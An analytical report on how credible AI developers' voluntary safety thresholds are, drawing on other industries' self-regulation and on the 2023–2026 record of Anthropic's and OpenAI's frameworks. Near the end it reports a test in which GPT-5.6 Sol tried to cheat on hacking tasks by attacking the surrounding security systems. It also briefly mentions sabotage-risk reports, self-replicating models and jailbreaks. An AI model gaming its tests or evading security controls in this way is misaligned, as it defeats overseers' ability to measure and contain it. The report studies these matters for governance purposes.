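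Denmark offered much stronger incentives. Energy-intensive companies could get back almost all of a carbon tax if they signed an agreement, paid for an energy audit and made every improvement that would recover its cost quickly enough. A company that broke the agreement had to repay the whole rebate. The estimated savings were still only 2 to 8%, perhaps because the agreement required only measures that were already close to profitable.

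Incentives had a larger effect on how many companies took part. Britain's climate agreements gave companies relief from an energy tax and attracted nearly every eligible site, about 12,000. If members cut their emissions by 5%, a programme that covers 20% of an industry's emissions reduces the total by 1%, while one that covers 90% reduces it by 4.5%. A government can therefore get more from a voluntary programme by rewarding membership, even if each member does only slightly more than it would have done anyway.

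*The Effectiveness of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, by Morgenstern and Pizer, concludes that deep cuts in pollution require mandatory programmes. Its case studies support the claim that voluntary programmes rarely produce deep cuts. They show less about mandatory programmes, because they mostly compare voluntary programmes with no programme at all. A weak law, like the voluntary programmes, might cut pollution by no more than 5%, and a strong law might never pass.

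### What the successes share

The pledge to fit automatic emergency braking is the clearest success, and it had several advantages. Carmakers already had the technology and could fit it without redesigning their cars. Only 20 companies had to agree, and published progress reports showed which ones were behind. Anyone could check whether a car had the system. The regulator that arranged the pledge could also write a rule, and eventually did.

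| Voluntary limit | Cost of complying | Companies | Ease of checking | Chance of a law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking, 2016 | Low | 20 | Easy | Moderate | All complied, five of them in the last year |
| Car emissions, 1998 | High | Few, with collective targets | Easy in the laboratory, hard on the road | High | 71% of the promised cut |
| Responsible Care, 1989 | Each company decided | About 180 | Hard before outside certification | Moderate | No clear cut in pollution, probably fewer accidents |
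| Energy and climate programmes | Mostly low | Often hundreds or thousands | Hard, because nobody knows what firms would have done | Varied | Typically about 5% |

The ratings of cost, checking and the chance of a law are rough judgements, but the car emissions agreement is still a useful comparison with the braking pledge. It had most of the same advantages (few companies, an official test and a credible threat of regulation), but cutting emissions was expensive and the agreement failed. This suggests that the cost of complying matters a great deal. The collective target is another possible explanation, and one case is not enough to separate the two.

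The experience of America's nuclear power operators suggests that a costly scheme can succeed if it is enforced strongly enough. They set up their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose few members faced little competition. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who credits the institute with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. Companies that ignored its inspectors risked a penalty from outside the industry. Twice the institute passed its findings about a plant to the federal regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

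These cases support only a limited general claim. The four voluntary limits in the table differ in at least four ways, so several explanations fit the results equally well. Only the European carmakers have results under both a voluntary limit and a later legal one. Researchers also tend to study industries with good public data, and King and Lenox acknowledge that their investigation would have been almost impossible in many others. Companies may behave worse where nobody can measure what they do, and if so, the published studies make self-regulation look better than it is.

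Most of the evidence also concerns harms that build up gradually, where a company that achieves 71% of its target still delivers most of the promised benefit. An AI developer that applies the same share of safeguards against model theft may achieve almost nothing if a thief exploits the missing ones. The accident studies are closer to this problem, but their estimates are the least precise.

Testing an AI model and publishing the results is like fitting the brakes, because it is fairly cheap and outsiders can see whether a company has done it. Holding back a finished model while competitors sell theirs is more like redesigning a range of engines. The record of other industries gives some reason to expect developers to keep promises to test and publish without a law. A promise to hold back a model is more likely to need a penalty for the company that breaks it and a test that the company cannot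 easily learn to pass.

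## What makes a company's safety threshold credible

Economists call a promise a credible commitment if keeping it will still be in the promiser's interest when the time comes. Carmakers kept their promise to fit automatic emergency braking, which was cheap, but broke an expensive promise to cut emissions. An AI developer's promise to hold back a dangerous model is also expensive, and most of the cost comes only when the model is ready to sell.

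A promise can be sincere without being credible. A chief executive may sign a framework fully intending to pause, then find two years later that pausing would lose the company its largest customers to a rival. A company that never believed in its promise will still keep it if breaking it would hurt the company more than keeping it.

In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi recounts how Dario Amodei answered a critic by listing decisions that had cost Anthropic money, including strict filtering of biology questions and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. The critic's own list included Anthropic's retreat from its promise to stop regardless of what rivals did. Costly decisions are evidence of what a company's leaders want now, but weaker evidence of what they will do when stopping would cost far more.

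### Why a company may break a promise it meant

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) describes a problem called time inconsistency, in which the best plan today stops being the best plan later, even though nobody's goals have changed. In one of its examples, a government wants nobody to live on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not build dams to protect houses there. But if people build houses anyway, the government's best choice is to build the dams. Builders can foresee this, so they ignore the announcement.

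A developer's incentive to follow its safety framework can weaken over time. The framework may help the developer most when it is new, by reassuring officials and attracting safety-minded recruits. By the time a model reaches the threshold, the developer has already received many of these benefits and now faces the losses from stopping.

Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) explains why people sometimes gain by removing their own options. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so its enemy knows it will fight. An AI developer cannot easily do this, because it can still release any model it has. The closest equivalent would be to give an outsider a veto over releases.

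A company can also make its threshold credible by putting something valuable at risk. Oliver Williamson's *Credible Commitments* (1983) calls such assets hostages, after the relatives whom rulers once handed over to guarantee a treaty. In business, a hostage is an asset, such as a deposit, that the promiser loses if it breaks the promise. Williamson argued that the hostage should be worth more to the giver than to the holder, who might otherwise invent a breach to keep it.

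A developer that commits to a safety threshold mainly puts its reputation at risk if it breaks the commitment. Reputation is an imperfect guarantee because rivals may gain from the developer losing it, which gives them a reason to allege breaches that never happened. A developer could offer a better guarantee by leaving a large sum with a trustee, who would give it to charity if an arbiter found a breach.

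### How long a company will keep a pause

Suppose a pause costs a developer $0.5 billion a week in lost sales. If the developer breaks its promise to pause and somebody notices, it loses $4 billion through lost customers, resignations and lawsuits. The chance that somebody notices is one half, so a breach costs $2 billion on average. The developer keeps the pause if

c × w ≤ q × L

Here c is the weekly cost of delay, w the length of the pause in weeks, q the chance that somebody notices a breach and L the loss if they do. With these invented figures, the developer will honour a pause of up to four weeks. If a rival catches up, customers can switch, so a week's delay might cost $1 billion and the developer would honour a pause of only up to two weeks.

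| Weekly cost of delay | Longest pause if the chance of notice is 50% | Longest pause if it is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | 4 weeks | 7.2 weeks |
| $1 billion | 2 weeks | 3.6 weeks |

If the safeguards take three weeks to build, the developer's promise to pause is credible only until its rival catches up. Better detection of broken promises can offset most of the effect of losing the lead. With a 90% chance that a breach would be noticed, the developer would keep a three-week pause even when level with its rival.

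The result changes if nobody knows how long the pause will last. Suppose engineers estimate that the safeguards need three more weeks, and give the same estimate three weeks later and again three weeks after that. Each time, the rest of the pause appears to cost $1.5 billion, less than a breach would, and the developer cannot recover the money it has already lost. It may therefore pause for nine weeks, although it would have refused a nine-week pause at the start.

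The developer can also avoid a breach by changing its promise. Everyone will see the change, but the developer can truthfully say that it broke nothing. If the resulting criticism and resignations cost it $1 billion, the developer will rewrite the promise rather than accept a pause of more than two weeks, or more than one week once the rival has caught up. A threshold's credibility therefore depends on the cheapest way out of it, which in this example is to amend the promise rather than break it.

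### How the wording affects credibility

A precise promise makes a breach easier to notice. Anthropic's first framework required tests every three months, and in 2024 the company reported that it had finished one round three days late. Nobody could have identified the delay as a breach if the company had promised to test "regularly". Anthropic then extended the interval to six months, partly to avoid rushed tests.

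Capability thresholds are rarely as clear as a deadline. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) cites a British government recommendation to make thresholds specific enough that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model has met them.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how hard it is to set a credible threshold. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a developer reaches this threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. A developer also reaches it by observing or expecting AI progress at twice the normal rate, if automation plausibly explains much of the increase. Twice the rate means two years' progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies the effective scale of training by 9, a year at double the rate multiplies it by 81.

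The arithmetic is exact, but someone has to estimate how fast AI would have improved without its own help. Anthropic revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July, when it acknowledged that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR could not settle the question despite having extensive access to private data.

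A company can also be vague about how it will respond when a threshold is crossed. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, objects that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it specifies little about the level of assurance OpenAI needs. But precision has drawbacks too. In 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance because fixed tests might miss new dangers or trigger safeguards too early.

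The power to amend a framework matters at least as much as its wording. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the company's framework, propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect, so it need not give advance notice. But it records every change in a public log, which makes it difficult to weaken the framework unnoticed.

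A notice period would make it much harder for a developer to escape a safety commitment by amending it. If a developer had to give eight weeks' notice before weakening a threshold, it could not avoid a four-week pause this way, because the pause would end before the change took effect. The developer could still tighten its thresholds immediately.

Board oversight can also make it harder for a company to abandon its threshold, especially if the directors have less to lose from a pause than the managers do. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether its risk assessment is adequate and what to do about a model, then inform the board and the trust. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose, the board and the trust must both approve the report, which makes those risks harder to use as an excuse.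 OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) is looser, stating only that an internal advisory group "may" review the company's decisions, with oversight from a committee of its nonprofit's board.

Employees are often the people most likely to notice a breach. Anthropic promises to show its complete risk reports to at least 200 of them. If each had just a 1% chance of exposing a breach, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would do so is

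1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%

If only 20 employees saw the reports, the chance of notice would be 18%. In the earlier example, an 87% chance would support a pause of almost seven weeks. Assuming independence overstates these chances, however, because employees who own shares have a common reason to stay quiet.

Employees are more likely to speak up if they have some protection. Anthropic lets staff report suspected breaches anonymously, promises to protect them from retaliation and gives the board a quarterly summary. It also promises that no agreement will stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. But when an internal report proves correct and serious, the company is required to tell only the board, not the public, and a breach that stays inside the company does little harm to its reputation.

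Regular public reports help outsiders notice changes. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months. It also publishes a list of safety goals, which it describes as public targets rather than "hard commitments". According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company built an automated system for testing its biological weapons filters by October 2026, ahead of a January 2027 deadline. Outsiders can read that report, but Anthropic itself judged whether it had met the goal.

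*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a definition of accountability that requires both information and a body that can question the company and impose consequences. Public reports provide only the information. Rost rates AI developers' voluntary commitments as having the weakest institutional design of the six arrangements he compares, though he made all the ratings himself and presents his wider findings as hypotheses.

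### When the law enforces a voluntary promise

A company can face legal consequences for misleading people about a promise it made voluntarily. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the FTC Act, which forbids deceptive business practices. The agency considers a claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and matters to their decisions. The FTC has long used this rule against companies that broke their own privacy policies, and it could apply the same reasoning to a safety framework.

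The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It obtains an order and can then seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating a 2012 privacy order. That is more than the entire loss from a breach in the example above, but it came seven years after the order and followed a second alleged offence.

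An AI developer could argue in its defence that it had only described an aim, or that people choosing a chatbot don't care about its threshold for weapons. If it amended its framework openly before releasing a model, it might not have deceived anyone. Consumer law is therefore more useful against a company that secretly breaches its framework than against one that openly weakens it.

Securities law applies a similar test by forbidding companies to mislead investors about facts that matter to the value of their shares. It became more relevant to AI thresholds when Anthropic went public in late 2026. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes an amended prospectus in which Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had published its assessment that its newest model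 did not meet the threshold, while acknowledging that this was uncertain.

These statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's expected progress. But investors can sue over a materially false statement in a prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive them. This gives a developer a strong reason to check what it writes there, and also a reason to describe its thresholds more vaguely.

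American courts often treat codes of conduct as too aspirational to mislead investors. In 2017, a federal appeals court rejected a suit that Hewlett-Packard shareholders brought after the chief executive broke the company's ethics code. More specific statements about safety can be costly. In 2023, the Brazilian mining company Vale agreed to pay $55.9 million to settle the US securities regulator's accusation that it had misled investors about the safety of its dams. One of the dams had collapsed in 2019, killing 270 people.

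Securities law protects investors' money rather than the public's safety. A company that truthfully announces that it will ignore its threshold has not misled its investors. Some may welcome the decision, but investors won't always prefer speed. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* notes that the company's shares rose 8% when it announced a delay to its next model, though one day's price may reflect other news.

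A legal agreement about who controls a company can do more. When OpenAI reorganised its business in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California could have challenged the plan in court, because a nonprofit controlled the company and they supervise charities. They agreed not to object on several conditions:

- The nonprofit keeps the power to appoint and remove the directors of the for-profit company.
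- On safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, and not the financial interests of shareholders.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards, and can halt the release of a model.
- OpenAI must notify the attorneys general before it makes major changes to its governance.

The attorneys general did not set a capability threshold, and OpenAI can still rewrite its Preparedness Framework. But their conditions give OpenAI's safety committee a power that managers cannot remove by rewriting that document. The value of the conditions depends on whether the committee will use this power and whether the attorneys general would go to court if the company ignored the committee.

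Companies can limit their legal exposure by keeping voluntary promises separate from the documents that laws require, as OpenAI does. OpenAI's voluntary and legally required documents may define catastrophic risk differently, according to its *Frontier Governance Framework*. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. A critic discussed by thezvi objects that this framework contains no binding rules on how Anthropic uses its models internally.

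### The case for voluntary thresholds and the case against

Developers can write and revise thresholds quickly. Anthropic changed its definition of automated research twice within about three months, after discussion revealed problems with the wording. A legislature might take years to make the same correction. Developers also know more about their models than outsiders do. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, argues that outsiders struggle to judge the pace of AI progress because most research happens inside the leading companies (quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*).

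Voluntary thresholds can also help produce better laws. According to the Carnegie Endowment's primer, companies can try different tests and safeguards and learn which are practical. Thresholds also give companies a reason to prepare early. A developer that expects to reach one in two years knows roughly when it will need stronger security and can hire people to build it.

The primer's most ambitious argument is that thresholds could create a "race to the top". If developers can sell a powerful model only once it has strong safeguards, they have to compete at building those safeguards. Researchers who worry about AI may prefer to work for the safer company, and banks and hospitals may prefer to buy from it. In the earlier example, if a developer's safety record earned it an extra $0.1 billion a week during a pause, the net cost of delay would fall to $0.4 billion a week, and the developer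 would keep to a pause of five weeks instead of four.

Anthropic's policy could encourage such a race because it promises a significant effort to match any significantly better safeguard that a competitor introduces, but only if Anthropic can do so at a similar or lower cost. It does not promise to delay a model in the meantime. Customers' preferences also provide only a limited incentive for safety. A hospital will pay for a model that protects patients' records, but it has less reason to pay more for one that refuses to help a stranger build a weapon.

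The strongest argument against voluntary thresholds is that they become harder to keep as they become more important. The abilities that make a model dangerous often make it valuable too. For example, a model that can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems is useful both to criminals and to companies that want to fix their own systems. As such a model nears release, each week of delay costs the developer more, yet the developer still judges its own tests and can change its own commitment.

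Anthropic accepts much of this argument. It lists safeguards that it thinks the whole industry needs, but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to oversee all the leading developers and judge whether their safety arguments are adequate. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work* that when Amodei called for mandatory thresholds in November, he also proposed that regulators should be able to block the training, internal use and release of models. A company can be right that its own promises are weak even if it has a commercial reason to want its rivals regulated.

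Speed and expertise are good reasons to let developers draft thresholds and suggest changes, but much weaker reasons to let them decide whether to obey a threshold once a model has reached it.

### Whether an escape clause ruins a commitment

An escape clause lets a developer relax its threshold in specified circumstances, usually in response to a rival's actions. Critics attacked OpenAI's clause when it appeared in April 2025 (Fortune, 2025). One objection to such clauses is that a developer most needs to be bound when a rival is putting pressure on it. Defenders can reply that the developer would break an unconditional promise anyway, so admitting this in advance is more honest.

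The earlier example shows when each side is right. Suppose the developer would lose nothing by using an escape clause when a rival has caught up.

| Pause the safeguards need | No rival nearby | Rival level, no escape clause | Rival level, with escape clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 weeks | Kept | Kept | Excused |
| 2 to 4 weeks | Kept | Broken | Excused |
| More than 4 weeks | Broken | Broken | Excused |

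If the promised pause is three weeks, the developer does the same thing when a rival is level, with or without the escape clause. But the clause preserves the developer's reputation, which it can then stake on its promise about the next model, and lets others know not to rely on the pause. If the promised pause is two weeks or less, the clause is harmful because it excuses the developer from a promise it would have kept. A better clause would let the developer shorten the pause to two weeks but not abandon it.

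The developer may also claim the exception when no rival is close. A three-week pause would cost it $1.5 billion, so it will make a false claim if it expects that to cost less. Such a clause is therefore less damaging if outsiders can easily check whether a rival is close.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets four conditions for adjusting the company's safety requirements. OpenAI must confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. The public acknowledgement makes a false claim riskier for the company, and the last condition prevents it from abandoning its safeguards altogether. But OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the first and third conditions.

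Under its current policy, Anthropic's promises to delay a highly capable model depend on its competitors. It will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, until it either has a strong argument that the risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models have good safeguards and its own are worse. Neither promise applies if one careless competitor is close behind, though Anthropic writes that it would still "strongly consider" pausing.

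OpenAI's safeguards stay in place unless the company confirms that a rival has changed the risks, so they still apply when the evidence is unclear. Anthropic's duty to delay begins only when it has strong evidence about its rivals, and the company admits that it will often lack the information to know whether that condition is met. Unclear evidence therefore does not require a delay, which makes Anthropic's commitment weaker than OpenAI's, even though it describes the circumstances in more detail.

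Anthropic had earlier described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The company now argues that some of its old commitments make sense only if other companies match them, as *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, explains. GovAI also notes that the company did not weaken any of its existing safeguards when it dropped its promise to pause. A commenter in the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objects that if the promise had always depended on other companies, Anthropic could have written that at the start. The criticism is fair, because people who relied on the unconditional version learned about the exception only when the company changed the policy.

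Older institutions have combined a firm rule with an exception. Michael Bordo and Finn Kydland argue in *The Gold Standard As a Rule* (1995) that countries could suspend their promise to exchange money for gold during a war without destroying confidence in it, because people expected them to restore it afterwards at the old price. Britain suspended gold payments in 1797, while at war with France, and resumed them in 1821. Everyone could see whether there was a war, so the government could not easily use the exception as an excuse in peacetime.

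A rival's release of a dangerous model is harder to verify than a war, and OpenAI's four conditions for relaxing its safeguards in response do not include a date for restoring them. OpenAI could make the clause more credible by having an independent body confirm the release and by letting each exception expire after 60 days unless that body renewed it.

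## What AI developers did as their thresholds came near

A developer has good reason to keep a promise that is easy to keep, and to rewrite a demanding one before it has to meet it. AI developers have now made enough promises, and built capable enough models, to check whether they do this. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, because both have had models at or near a threshold and have published dated accounts of what they did next.

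### The White House commitments of 2023

Nobody had the job of checking whether companies kept the safety pledge they gave the Biden White House in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 signatories. Seven had signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. The paper split the pledge's eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company asks outsiders to attack its models to find weaknesses. A company earned a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that the answer was yes.

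The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 points, and Apple did worst with 13%. The six companies that then belonged to the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) took the top six places. The pledge probably suited them better, since they all build large models and some later signatories mostly do not.

Companies scored lowest on protecting their model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia. This commitment had three questions, so the other five companies must have earned about eight of their 15 available points. The result seems odd at first, because theft of the weights hurts the developer itself, so companies should need little persuading to prevent it.

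The most likely explanation is that the scores measure what companies disclose. Companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, and they have good reason not to describe their security to potential attackers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a zero means they found no published proof, though they think most companies could reveal more without harming themselves. The 17% figure is good evidence that the public cannot tell whether companies kept their security promise, but it is only weak evidence that they broke it.

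High scores also call for some caution, because a company that already tested its models before July 2023 would earn the points for testing without changing anything. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, six months after signing a pledge, what they have done to fulfil it and whether they would have done it anyway.

The median company scored about 18% in the 2025 evaluation of twelve published frameworks, which is the closest thing to a grade for the 2024 Seoul pledge. The score for the White House pledge was about three times as high, but the two are not comparable because the White House graders looked for any action that matched a promise, while the framework graders judged the quality of a document. Neither score measures what a company does when a model reaches its threshold.

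### Anthropic's first two years

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the baseline for existing models. ASL-3 was stricter and applied to models that could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic left the higher levels largely undefined. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the central rule, which says the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fall behind.

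In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety policy and admitted several lapses besides the tests it had finished three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as prompting it to reason step by step. Such a lapse matters more than a missed deadline because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. In one area, Anthropic had not designed its tests to show whether a model was still short of the danger by the margin the policy called for, a factor of six in the effective scale of its training. Anthropic judged that all the lapses posed minimal risk.

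Anthropic then rewrote its policy and dropped the factor-of-six margin, saying that nobody could yet predict such margins with confidence. It also downgraded its threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive without human help. Under the new policy, reaching that threshold would prompt only more tests and faster preparation, instead of automatically triggering stricter safeguards. In March 2025 the company stopped promising to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below.

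The October version also added a threshold for models that speed up AI research, and the March version added one for models that could substantially help a moderately funded state build weapons. But the company was replacing numbers and deadlines with its own judgement.

### The safeguards of May 2025

The first real test came with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's rule required the ASL-3 safeguards if a model reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below one. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* says the company switched on the safeguards without having established whether Opus 4 needed them. Anthropic called this a precaution, but its own rule required the safeguards in cases of doubt, so it seems fairer to count this as a threshold that the company kept to.

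The threshold also made Anthropic prepare. In October 2024, seven months before the launch, the company published a plan for the ASL-3 safeguards. The plan included classifiers (separate models that screen users' requests and the main model's answers), slower checks for suspicious patterns, and a procedure for fixing new jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's restraints. Anthropic later wrote that the policy had given it an incentive to develop more accurate classifiers, and that it had introduced the safeguards at reasonable cost.

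This episode is the best evidence that a capability threshold changed what an AI developer did. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic itself, but the published plan makes it hard to argue that the company made up the story afterwards. If the safeguards were affordable, as claimed, the episode shows that a developer will keep to a threshold at moderate expense, but not what it would do at great expense.

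Anthropic also made the standard easier to meet just before applying it. Its ASL-3 security rules had required the company to guard against theft by any insider except a highly sophisticated employee working for a foreign state. From 14 May 2025, the exception covered all sophisticated insiders and anyone a state had recruited or coerced.

Anthropic reasoned that the danger from weapons came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. It also thought that few employees could steal the weights. The argument has some merit, but a single thief who published the weights would give everyone a model without safeguards. The timing is a bigger problem, because when a company changes a standard in the same month it first has to meet it, outsiders cannot tell whether the argument or the deadline led to the change.

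A forum post, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, accused the company of changing a commitment before the release. One reader wondered whether Anthropic had broken any commitment, since it never declared that Opus 4 had passed the threshold. Precautionary compliance has a weakness here, because a developer that treats a model as if it had crossed a threshold can put off formally finding that it has, and so delay any duty that begins only with that finding.

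### Why Anthropic dropped the promise to pause

By early 2026 Anthropic was close to another threshold, for models that can automate AI research. On 10 February it determined that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed it. Anthropic admitted that a crossing was becoming hard to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, much as the policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold. This precaution was easy to take because writing a report is far less burdensome than pausing.

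Two weeks later, on 24 February, the company published version 3.0 of the policy, which dropped the unconditional promise to pause. The company now committed to delaying a highly capable model only in circumstances that depended on its rivals, such as when it had a clear lead.

Anthropic gave several reasons. It had found its thresholds much more ambiguous than it expected, especially in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. It had supported a large laboratory trial to settle the matter, but the results were also ambiguous, partly because such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the end. The company had hoped that reaching a threshold would produce evidence to persuade rivals and governments to act, but an uncertain result was unlikely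 to persuade anyone.

Anthropic was also disappointed that governments had moved slowly on safety and cared more about competitiveness and growth. The higher safety levels might require measures that no company could take alone. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, an American research institute, on protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers. RAND's strictest security standard was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security services. If Anthropic had promised to pause until it met a standard like that, the pause might have lasted indefinitely.

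Anthropic could have kept the promise in name by defining the higher levels so loosely that it would easily meet them. It decided this would defeat the policy's purpose. That choice deserves some credit, because outsiders would have found a quiet redefinition much harder to notice.

Anthropic argues more broadly that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". But Anthropic also writes that this situation "has not yet arisen" and that it wanted to prepare for it, so by its own account it changed the promise before it had to stop anything because of it.

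The new policy lists what Anthropic will do beside what it thinks every developer should do, which makes it unusually easy to see what the change weakened. Anthropic could follow its whole plan and still fall short of what it considers safe. For example, it recommends that developers protect models that could replace the rare experts needed to invent a new biological weapon, even against well-funded attackers. That would probably mean security one level below RAND's strictest. For its own models of this kind, Anthropic promises safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more kinds of use, and says it will help policymakers detect the threat.

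### The critics and the later revisions

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the new version as basically giving up on hard commitments. He nevertheless prefers an open retreat to a silent breach later, or to a change slipped in just before a release. An Anthropic insider, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied to the charge of bad faith in advance. The company had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop important commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

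The insider accepted that people had easily formed the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", as Odysseus did so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. One critic went further in the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on another forum, writing that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. He had been asking because he suspected Anthropic of breaking a separate promise not to advance AI capabilities. Employees had answered that any such promise was vague, but that the scaling policy was an explicit commitment he should hold them to.

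Both accounts can be true, since the text allowed revision while some of the staff described it as binding. If the critic's account is accurate, the company had already benefited from the promise by 2026, because it had used it to answer people who doubted its intentions. Dropping the promise at that point avoided a future burden. Time inconsistency of this kind doesn't require anyone to have lied in 2023.

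Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In April it clarified that it could still pause whenever it chose, and it strengthened the outside review of its risk reports. In May it redefined its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. In July it specified that the threshold for automated research would not count as crossed if AI tools sped up research but overall progress did not accelerate.

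If research would have slowed to half its normal rate without AI tools, and the tools bring it back to normal, AI has doubled the pace of research. Under Anthropic's reading, however, the model has not crossed the threshold. The threshold is meant to catch a runaway acceleration, and Anthropic reasons that steady progress under these conditions is more likely to continue than to speed up. This is a sensible reading of the threshold's purpose, but it also makes the threshold harder to reach, and Anthropic adopted it when the company was already finding it difficult to rule out that a model had crossed the threshold.

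The July version also cut the number of employees who must see the complete risk reports, from all staff with ordinary clearance to at least 200. The others receive a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said it was growing and that some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely.

### OpenAI reaches its Critical threshold

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and replaced it in April 2025. The new version allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model, and it removed persuasion from the dangers that could trigger a threshold. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, which is the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The company said it would deal with political manipulation through its rules for users.

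If a model reached the Critical level, the framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" until the company had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework described controls for models at the High level but none for Critical ones. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, OpenAI announced stronger safeguards and more testing with outside experts. In February 2026 it treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for its Astra model. It paused any work on the model that did not meet tighter security controls, and extended its monitoring of risky actions to every use of Astra as an agent, including during training.

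Other work on the model continued. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), on 18 August some Astra training and testing already met the new requirements, while a significant number of projects remained on hold. On 1 September the company announced both that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. It released the model two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). The episode took 27 days from the first public warning to the release.

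Whether OpenAI followed its framework depends on how strictly one reads it. The instruction to halt applied to a model that had reached the Critical level, and OpenAI made that finding only when it was satisfied with its safeguards, so on this reading it never had to stop. A stricter reader would object that OpenAI strongly suspected in early August that the model had reached that level, and kept developing it while still working out the new standard. The framework also called for extra safeguards on models "forecasted to reach" the Critical level, which OpenAI added. OpenAI partly followed the spirit of the rule by stopping the work it considered unsafe and allowing the rest.

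OpenAI had expected to update the framework first but did not. On 18 August it was still rewriting the document, most of which dated back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later OpenAI was still using the 2025 definition of Critical and did not mention a new version. This was not a breach, because OpenAI had stated an expectation rather than made a promise. But the update would have told outsiders what a Critical standard was before OpenAI announced that it had met one.

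OpenAI published some evidence for its safeguards. In tests that used jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards were meant to catch the requests that Astra did not refuse. In another test, OpenAI gave the models very difficult hacking tasks and the chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way 56% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI designed and ran these tests itself, and a model that behaves well in a test built around the last accident may still fail in a new way.

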